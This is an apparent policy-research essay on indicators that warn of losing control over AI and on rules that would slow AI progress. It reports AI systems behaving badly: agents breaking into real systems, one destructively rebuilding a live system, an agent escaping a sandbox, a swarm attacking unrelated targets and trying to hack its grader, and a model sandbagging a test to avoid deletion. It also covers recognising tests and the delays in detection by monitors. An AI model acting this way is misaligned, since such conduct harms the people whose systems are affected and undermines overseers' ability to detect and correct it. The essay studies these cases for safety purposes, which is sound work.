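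Other industries practise parts of this. Airline pilots rehearse engine and automation failures in simulators. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often after it found an increase in manual handling errors. At least once every three years, North American grid operators must test the generators that can restart a dead grid without outside power. US securities rules require stock exchanges to test their backup arrangements with important trading firms at least once a year.

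These drills test only part of a plan. Grid operators test individual generators and rehearse the rest of their restart plan, because a full test would require a continent-wide blackout. Staff who know about a drill can prepare for it, and a company can't rehearse a legislature's decision. A sudden, large shutdown could also cause the damage it is meant to prevent, so the safest drills begin with a small part of a service.

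Repeated drills would test for slowing recovery more directly than old records, because the size of the disturbance is known. If restoring a service takes four hours one year, six the next and nine the year after, the trend is clear without statistical analysis. If recovery time keeps growing by half each year, the next drill will take 13.5 hours. An operator who can tolerate an outage of at most 12 hours would know a year ahead that recovery is about to take too long.

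Public figures on recovery times from AI failures come mostly from accidents. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was assigned a routine bug and chose to delete and rebuild the live system as the most efficient fix. *Signals in the Noise* puts the resulting outage at 13 hours. Amazon is a large technology company that still had its engineers, and a company that had replaced them might need much longer to recover.

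*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report with a more detailed timeline. An agent had found an unauthorised way to reach an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Faster detection would have saved little time, since most of the delay came after the review had begun.

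### When an AI system recognises the test

Unlike a generator, an AI system might perform better because it recognises that it is being inspected. This possibility makes shutdown drills, and any warning based on behavioural tests, less reliable.

For a November 2026 note, METR used AI agents to investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often by noticing that the environment looks fake or that the task is a *honeypot*, a staged opportunity to misbehave.

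A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how large these effects were, or whether they made the model look safer or more dangerous.

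*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives an idea of how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts at one honeypot task. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent.

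Fable 5.2 barely cheated in most of the honeypots, so Peralice at first thought it might be unusually honest. But it still exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task, and seemed to lie and overclaim about as much as another Claude model. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the findings are right, anyone tracking only the honeypot scores would have mistaken better recognition of tests for better behaviour.

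Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI models' safety decisions in tests with similar ones in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's objective changed its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects. The gaps were largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the objective.

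*AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind study that placed honeypots in real codebases, found that models which recognised a test usually schemed less. Some schemed anyway, so there is no simple way to correct test results for recognition. Because the researchers had given the models conflicting goals, the study is better evidence about the effect of recognition than about how often ordinary models scheme.

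Capability tests have a similar weakness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a chemistry test contained a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. OpenAI's o3 worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed. If a model hides an ability, a warning that depends on measuring that ability will come too late.

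Suppose a company runs 300 shutdown drills and its AI system obeys every time. If the drills are a fair sample of real shutdowns, the company can be 95 percent confident that the system would resist less than about 1 percent of the time. But if the system recognises 90 percent of the drills and always obeys in those, only the other 30 are informative. The upper limit on its rate of resistance then rises to about 10 percent, and the company may not know which 30 drills to count.

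The UK AI Security Institute studies both questions together. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also examined how well and how readily the models distinguished tests from real use, which helps in deciding how much weight to give the sabotage results.

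Drills that test people and equipment depend less on whether the model expects them. A physical switch cuts the power either way, and a hospital can learn whether its nurses can run a ward without the software. Such drills can't show how an AI system would behave if it were trying to prevent the shutdown, but they do show whether people could manage once it was off, which is a large part of what evaluators need to know to apply a definition based on irreversibility.

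### Detection delays in the incidents of 2026

Real incidents avoid the problem of staged tests. The dates of several incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how long people take to notice an AI agent misbehaving.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs a breach by an AI agent from documents that the Australian government released. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.

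OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, using an address for tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it nine days after the email, about 92 days after the breach. OpenAI told no one in the Australian government for the first 83 of those days.

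Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for longer. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during security tests. McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, dates the earliest incident to April. OpenAI's disclosure of a similar breach on 21 July had prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts, and it found and published the three cases within nine days of that disclosure.

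The search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth breach, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Incident | Time until the developer noticed | How the developer found it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot | 15 minutes | Automatic monitoring |
| OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | Retrospective review |
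| Earliest of Anthropic's first three breaches | About three to four months | Search after another company's disclosure |
| Anthropic's fourth breach | Between six and eight months | Extra transcripts that the first search had missed |

The evidence was in the transcripts all along, so the difference between minutes and months came mainly from whether anyone was watching at the time. This is partly good news, since companies can improve monitoring. Rein also observes that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. That may not last. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

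None of these breaches was close to a point of no return, but such delays would matter a lot in a faster incident. In the earlier example of a rogue program, the team can't win once there are 200 copies. A program that starts with one copy and doubles every night passes that number after eight nights. Detecting it within 15 minutes would leave plenty of time to respond, but detecting it after 54 days would be far too late.

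The table almost certainly makes detection look better than it is, because it includes only incidents that somebody found. A breach still undiscovered after a year would have the longest delay. The table also covers two companies that chose or had reason to search their records, and their experience may not be typical.

### Detection from public information

Outsiders could shorten some of these delays if they could spot trouble without waiting for the developer. *Signals in the Noise* explores this using methods from open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information. It draws on interviews with 14 specialists and rates 12 kinds of trace by how feasible they are to collect and how useful they would be.

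Two scored highly on both. One is the conversation logs that users publish, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, already collects. The Centre has documented hundreds of incidents of concerning behaviour. The other is output that doesn't fit its purpose, such as work far more thorough than the task requires, or skills worthy of a national intelligence agency applied to something trivial.

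The specialists had the most confidence in monitoring network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An escaped agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of these companies for every step of its reasoning. But outsiders can see only some of this traffic, so the paper rates the feasibility of monitoring it as medium. An agent that runs on its own hardware wouldn't produce this traffic. Evidence that a system is copying itself across other computers would be just as valuable, but is hard to get without a regulator's powers.

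Timing is the weakest trace of AI activity. An account that posts every few milliseconds for days is probably not run by a person, but an AI system can avoid detection by posting more slowly. For gradual disempowerment, procurement records and budgets may be more useful. They are easy to collect and could show that an institution is handing work over to AI systems without ever having formally decided to.

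The paper concludes that analysts can't use open sources to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. The most informative records, such as a company's internal logs, are private. No one has tested the methods on a confirmed loss of control, because none has occurred by the paper's definition. The paper's ratings summarise expert opinion rather than measured detection rates.

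### Which indicators deserve to be called early warnings

An indicator that warns of a point of no return should change early enough for people to respond before they lose the ability to correct course. It should also measure that ability fairly directly, and an AI system shouldn't be able to get a good result merely by recognising that it is being tested. Few available measurements meet these requirements.

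| Indicator | Does it qualify? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to restore a service without AI, from repeated drills | Yes, for that service | Few comparable results for AI; doesn't cover political control |
| Number of people who can still run a service without AI | Yes, if the minimum is roughly known | The minimum is usually a guess |
| Time between misbehaviour and a person stopping it | Partly; it measures response time but not the remaining margin | Undetected incidents are missing |
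| Rising variance or autocorrelation | Not yet for AI | Needs long records and the right kind of tipping point |
| Behaviour in alignment tests | Only with evidence that it matches real use | Models may recognise the test |
| Capability scores and pretraining loss | No, though they help estimate how fast the margin is shrinking | They don't measure whether people can correct anything |

Restoration time is the best candidate for a warning sign. It can be used directly to calculate a deadline, ordinary staff can measure it, and its trend would be visible while the service was still working well. But the case for it rests mostly on engineering practice. It hasn't predicted a loss of control over AI, and a country could pass every drill for its hospitals and power stations while a small group took over its government.

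No indicator has a known rate of false alarms either, which limits how strongly anyone should react to a warning. Suppose the chance of approaching a point of no return in a given year is 2 percent, and an indicator detects 80 percent of such approaches but gives a false alarm in 10 percent of the other years. Over 1,000 years, it would give 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so a warning would raise the probability from 2 percent to about 14 percent. That would justify a closer look and some inexpensive precautions, but it would be weak grounds for shutting down an industry. If a second, equally accurate indicator made its errors independently, warnings from both in the same year would raise the probability to about 57 percent. Real indicators would rarely be independent, since the same unreported incident or mistaken assumption could mislead both.

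## Rules triggered by the pace of progress

Companies and governments can turn a growth definition into a rule by writing a *trigger*, a measured condition that obliges a company or government to act once it is met. Whoever writes the trigger has to decide what to measure, who measures it, what the threshold is and what action is required. Most such rules aim at *pacing*, deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safeguards can keep up.

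Some quantities make a rule much easier to apply than others. Suppose a law bans a company from training larger models if its systems' time horizon doubles in less than three and a half months. METR's recent estimates of the doubling time range from three to four months, so a company and its regulator could use the same data and disagree about whether the law applies.

A threshold for the level of capability avoids this problem because nobody has to estimate a rate, and faster progress still triggers it sooner. Suppose OpenAI had to stop at a pretraining loss of 0.70. Starting from 0.76, it would reach that limit in about 2.7 years at the rate Cotra and colleagues calculated for the years before 2026, and in under five months at the rate since then.

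A rule can also apply to an event, such as the completion of a new model. The regulator then only has to decide which models count.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

AI companies have put triggers of this kind into their safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models improve. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents often. The 2025 versions of all three had thresholds for automated AI research, some based on what AI can do and others on how much faster research has become.

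| 2025 framework | Threshold for what AI can do | Threshold for how much research speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company | Dramatically accelerate the growth of effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips |
| OpenAI | Help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would; at the highest level, outperform human research scientists | Produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
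| Google DeepMind | Automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Substantially accelerate AI progress compared with historical rates |

The required actions differed too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly promised tighter security and further safety analysis. OpenAI promised that at its highest level it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

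OpenAI's speed threshold was the most precise, but it would have taken effect late. If progress must stay at five times the 2024 rate for three months before the rule applies, the company will by then have made as much progress as it would have made in 15 months at the 2024 rate. The terms "dramatically" and "substantially" are harder to apply. Even Anthropic's researchers were very unsure in October 2026 how to combine the evidence on the company's acceleration.

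These frameworks also leave the measuring to the company that would have to slow down, and that company can rewrite the threshold when a model approaches it.

### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since argued for stronger rules that would bind the whole industry. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thought researchers in 2026 could learn a great deal from current models about how AI goes wrong.

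Two developments had changed his mind about pace. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and they tried to hack the program that was grading them.

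The attack did little damage. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The acceleration directly supports limiting the pace of progress. The incident is a weaker argument because existing agents caused it, and delaying more capable agents helps only if developers meanwhile learn to prevent such behaviour. Amodei accepts this condition and believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time for alignment.

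Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to doing regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government support where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not propose halting training, and he expected progress to still seem fast.

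### Five principles for legislation

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible US law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes much of the detail. The outline has five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
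- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders with roughly the access of an employee would check whether safety practices are adequate and work as described.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve future models.
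- **Pacing the frontier.** Governments and companies would hold back the growth of capability itself.

Only the speed limit and the pacing principle restrict how fast a company may progress. The assessments, audits and evaluators would supply the measurements that such restrictions need and that the companies' own frameworks lack. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the public release or internal use of any model that poses an unacceptable risk.

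Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Dario Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, so that states could pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and also shares Amodei's view that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

The emphasis on pace was fairly new. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei listed automated AI research alongside cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as risks that should require mandatory testing. A confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in October, relied instead on expected harm. Its thresholds were over $1 billion in harm or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants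 AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. A model whose only dangerous ability was designing a better successor might never meet either threshold, although its successor could.

### How a waiting period works

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During that time, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve later ones. The wait is meant to draw a line between the two ends of what he describes as a spectrum of recursive self-improvement. At one end is using AI to write code that filters training data, which companies have done for years. At the other end, which AI can't yet reach, each model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding.

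The rule sets a minimum generation time, the length of one round of improvement. If a model can't contribute to research for 60 days after its training ends, a chain in which each model helps to build the next can add at most about six models a year. A 90-day wait allows four, and a 14-day wait allows 26. Ord's theorem implies that any fixed minimum generation time rules out a singularity, as long as each round adds a finite amount.

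Growth could still be very fast. If every link doubled capability, a 60-day wait would allow 64-fold growth in a year and a 90-day wait 16-fold. A 14-day wait would allow growth by a factor of 67 million, so something else, such as training time, would become the limit.

The word "significantly" creates a loophole. If a company improved its model in ten steps of 7 percent each, capability would almost double even though no single step looked significant. Evaluators would also have to decide which work counts as improving capabilities. A safety researcher might use the new model to find a bug in training code, and fixing the bug might make the next model more capable. Embedded evaluators could examine such cases, but the rule would then depend on their judgement, making it less automatic than the phrase "60 days" suggests.

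### Anthropic's 14 days and six weeks

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment before it began, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

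Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving over 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be part of a normal cycle, in which Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now use its computers for later stages of training. Another replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause. An embedded evaluator could check whether the pause was real by comparing the company's earlier training schedule with what it did.

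Several writers have estimated how much delay these measures would add. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) assumed that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop AI, and that nothing useful would happen during the waits. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Häggström called both assumptions optimistic, since there may be fewer than six generations left.

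*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a model of AI takeoff from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland, who works there, published estimates for earlier milestones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
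|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | About 2 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | About 3.5 to 5 months for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

By Häggström's method, six 60-day waits would add up to almost a year. Gould and Bostock get about a third of that, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. For the same reason, Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is a little too low. The pretraining delay happens once and leaves other research running, whereas a waiting period would apply to each new model.

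The modelled figures aren't independent, since they come from the same group's models, and Lifland says his are highly uncertain. He also assumed, generously, that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Still, all the estimates for the proposed measures fall well short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for. A longer wait might come closer, and he would let an agency impose one.

### OpenAI's limits on perplexity

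OpenAI has proposed limiting the models themselves. In November, its chief scientist, Pachocki, argued that developers should agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity carries the same information as pretraining loss. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a successor to today's *chain-of-thought monitors* as one example of such progress. Today's monitors check the reasoning a model writes as it works. Companies would also agree on common tests and ways to check one another's safety claims.

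This proposal combines the two families of definitions. Capability determines when developers have to stop, and people's ability to oversee AI determines when developers may continue. The limit might never delay anyone if monitoring improved quickly, but it would stay in force if monitoring didn't improve at all, however much money a company was losing. A waiting period, by contrast, ends after a set number of days even if no one has learned anything.

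Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

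The proposal supplies only two of the four parts of a trigger: a quantity and an outline of the required action. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed the limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Downes (2026) called the proposal a "fancy" way of saying that there are no limits.

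That fairly describes what the proposal currently requires, but not everything OpenAI has done. Altman and Brockman wrote in the same essay that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems, and that the pause had hurt it competitively. They conclude that careful companies need shared rules to avoid falling behind.

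### What a limit on pretraining would encourage

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises several difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledged: companies can't easily compare their perplexity figures, the figures aren't tied to tests that call for a particular response, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

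Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected that companies facing a cap on pretraining would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his essay. A badly designed task at that stage can teach a model to pursue the reward in ways that nobody wanted. Anthropic has thousands of these tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The cap could therefore shift progress towards the stage of training that Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

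A cap on pretraining could also block a less capable model and allow a more capable one. For example, a limit set between the losses of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that companies could spend the time before a limit is lifted finding better ways to train models, and that progress might then jump when the limit ends. OpenAI's recent loss curve may already contain a similar jump, if gw is right that the company applied two years of accumulated research at once. A sudden jump would give people less time to adjust than steady progress to the same level, so lifting a limit needs as much planning as imposing it.

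Kaplan's objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki's proposed limits would also include "other measurements". Kaplan wants measurements of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues likewise conclude that a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other pacing proposals, and could be part of a larger set of rules. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety argument, because it sets a specific number.

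The AI Futures Project's other preferred proposal is a cap on the computing power companies may spend on AI research. Lifland thinks this is more promising than letting companies proceed whenever safety has kept up with capability, because nobody yet has a reliable way to judge whether it has. A regulator could count chips and hours more easily than assess a company's argument about alignment. A cap would slow research with both old and new models, which a waiting period doesn't do. But it would not stop researchers from finding methods that get more out of the same computing power.

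### Proposals before the US government

Members of Congress have begun to write pace limits into bills. The most relevant is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks AI systems can complete continued to double every three to four months, it would grow to 23 to 64 times its current level by then. No such bill had become law by early December.

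Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with a listed "precursor" trait, and would pause advanced AI development. Because the traits describe the system itself, the ban would apply at any speed of progress. Such a list is hard to write. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

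The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is an agreement between the White House and the companies. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, Altman said the companies had agreed under it to establish standards and best practices for safety. He thought discussing perplexity could further those goals, which suggests that the accord itself sets no pace limit. Amodei wrote that the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Evaluators would make a pace limit easier to enforce, but someone would still have to set the limit.

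### Critics who want much more

Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks they fall far short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. The United States leads China by much less than that, so a purely domestic slowdown would use up the lead before the work was finished.

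He would prefer that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

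Their main disagreement is therefore about how hard alignment is. If it needs only a year or two of extra work, the American lead might be just long enough and a domestic law could achieve most of what is needed, but no domestic law could do that if alignment needs ten years. Neither essay proves its estimate, but underestimating the difficulty, as Amodei may be doing, would be harder to correct than overestimating it. Mowshowitz also objects that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

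In an earlier essay, Häggström compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. He also objects on moral grounds, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He notes that Anthropic hasn't adopted the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone.

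RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If the company thinks AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well with Anthropic in front, and 60 percent with a rival in front, then stopping alone looks like a bad bet.

The answer changes if stopping might persuade others to stop. Suppose an industry-wide slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 percent. Stopping alone would then be the better choice if it had more than a 57 percent chance of causing that slowdown. All of these figures are guesses, and a company has an interest in believing that the world is safer with it in the lead. But the calculation shows that the two sides would have to settle how rivals and governments would react.

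### Critics who want no slowdown

Opponents of any slowdown can cite benefits that Amodei himself describes. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 60-day delay in its arrival would result in about a million more deaths.

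This is a serious harm, but a small reduction in the risk of human extinction would outweigh it. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 60-day delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered that risk by a little over 0.01 percentage points. The argument against slowing down is therefore much stronger if a delay wouldn't reduce the risk. That could happen if companies wasted the time, or if the delay let a less careful developer take the lead.

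Pacing rules can also differ in how much they delay medicine. Under Amodei's waiting period, a hospital or drug company could start using a new model at once, because the wait restricts only its use in making AI more capable. Patients would lose out later, because the next model would arrive late. A limit on perplexity would hurt patients more, since it would stop companies from training a better model at all.

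### Threats that a pace rule would catch or miss

Pace rules are best suited to runaway AI research, especially if the danger comes from oversight lagging behind. In the earlier example, a regulator with a recovery time of two years loses control if AI gets more than five steps ahead of what the regulator understands. If AI advances three steps a year, the gap grows towards six. A rule that limited progress to 2.4 steps a year would keep the gap below five permanently.

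A single pause delays the loss of control but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the gap is 4.5 steps and all progress stops for six weeks while the regulator continues to learn. The gap falls to about 4.25 steps. After progress resumes, the gap takes almost four months to return to 4.5, so the six-week pause delays the loss of control by about five months. This benefit requires all progress to stop, whereas Anthropic's pretraining delay lets other research continue.

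Existing models can cause harm without further progress. A pace limit introduced in June would not have stopped OpenAI's agent from breaking into the Medicare portal that month. Pace limits also cannot recall a model whose weights are public, or restrain a developer in a country that has not adopted them.

Slower routes to loss of control might never trigger these rules. An economy can hand more and more decisions to AI while capability grows at a constant, permitted rate, or even after it has stopped growing. Pacing would give workers and legislatures more time to respond to gradual disempowerment, but they could not use a threshold for research speed or perplexity to decide when to start.

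Some pace rules could increase the risk that a few people seize power. A waiting period restricts how a company may use its newest model in AI research, but the company could still use it for strategy, persuasion or hacking. If a regulator also delayed the public release, a small group inside the company would have exclusive access for longer. Embedded evaluators would reduce this danger if they could see every internal use of the model, not only its use in research.

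Pace rules also don't adjust for changes in people's ability to respond. If a company dismissed the staff who could run a power grid without AI, the same rate of progress would become more dangerous, but the limit would stay the same.

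## Rules that protect the ability to reverse course

A government or company can also directly protect people's ability to correct mistakes. It might require developers to withdraw a dangerous model, limit what an AI agent can reach, or make hospitals keep enough staff to work without AI. These measures cost money every year, and most of the time nobody needs them. The main argument for paying for them comes from the economics of irreversible decisions.

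### What a way back is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve an ancient redwood forest or open it to logging. A society that preserves the forest can still log it later, but one that logs it can't get it back. If people expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, because they can still act on what they learn. Economists call this benefit *quasi-option value* or, loosely, *option value*. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in the same year.

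Suppose a company could deploy an AI system that would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that the system has a hidden flaw, in which case it would do harm worth 60 in the second period instead. By the end of the first period, tests will show whether it has the flaw.

| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw | 10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 | 6 |
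| Wait for the tests, then deploy only if the system is sound | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Deploy now, and withdraw if the tests find the flaw | 10 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 18 |

Someone who looked only at averages would deploy, because 6 is more than the zero from never deploying. Henry showed that replacing uncertain outcomes with their averages biases decisions towards irreversible choices.

Waiting helps only because of the tests. Without them, a company that waited would face the same odds in the second period, when deployment is worth −4 on average. It would not deploy, so waiting would be worth nothing. By this reasoning, a pause in AI development is also useless if nobody learns anything during it.

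Withdrawal can be useful even if it might fail. If it works with probability q, deploying now is worth 6 + 12q, which is better than waiting if q is above one in six. But if the flaw would cause a loss of 600 instead of 60, withdrawal has to work about 92 percent of the time for deploying now to be better. A shutdown procedure that is reliable enough for a scheduling system could be far too unreliable for a system that might cause a catastrophe.

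A company might not voluntarily pay for the ability to withdraw. In the example, that ability is worth 12, the difference between 18 and 6. But if the company would have to cover only 10 of the 60 in damage, deploying irreversibly is worth 16 to it, and being able to withdraw adds just 2. Most of the benefit goes to other people, which is a standard economic reason for a legal requirement.

### When delay is irreversible too

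The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that precautions can cause irreversible losses of their own. A patient who dies while a regulator reviews an AI-designed drug can't benefit from its later approval. A country that waits might also fall permanently behind a rival.

Small changes to the example can make deploying irreversibly better than waiting. If the first period's benefit were 13 instead of 10, deploying irreversibly would be worth 9, more than waiting. Or suppose that while a company waits, a rival might deploy the same system irreversibly, keeping the benefits and leaving everyone exposed to the flaw. If the chance of this is above 10 percent, waiting is worse than deploying irreversibly. The rival can make the same calculation, so both may rush even if both would prefer to wait.

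Sunstein's objection is a good one against waiting, but it is much weaker against deploying a system that can be withdrawn, because that choice also gains the first period's benefits. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take a similar approach to national strategy. They want the United States to maximise its decision-makers' long-term options without restricting the pace of AI progress. Sunstein's objection still applies fully when nobody can withdraw a system, as with a model whose weights are public.

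It is also hard to know what to guard against. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive.

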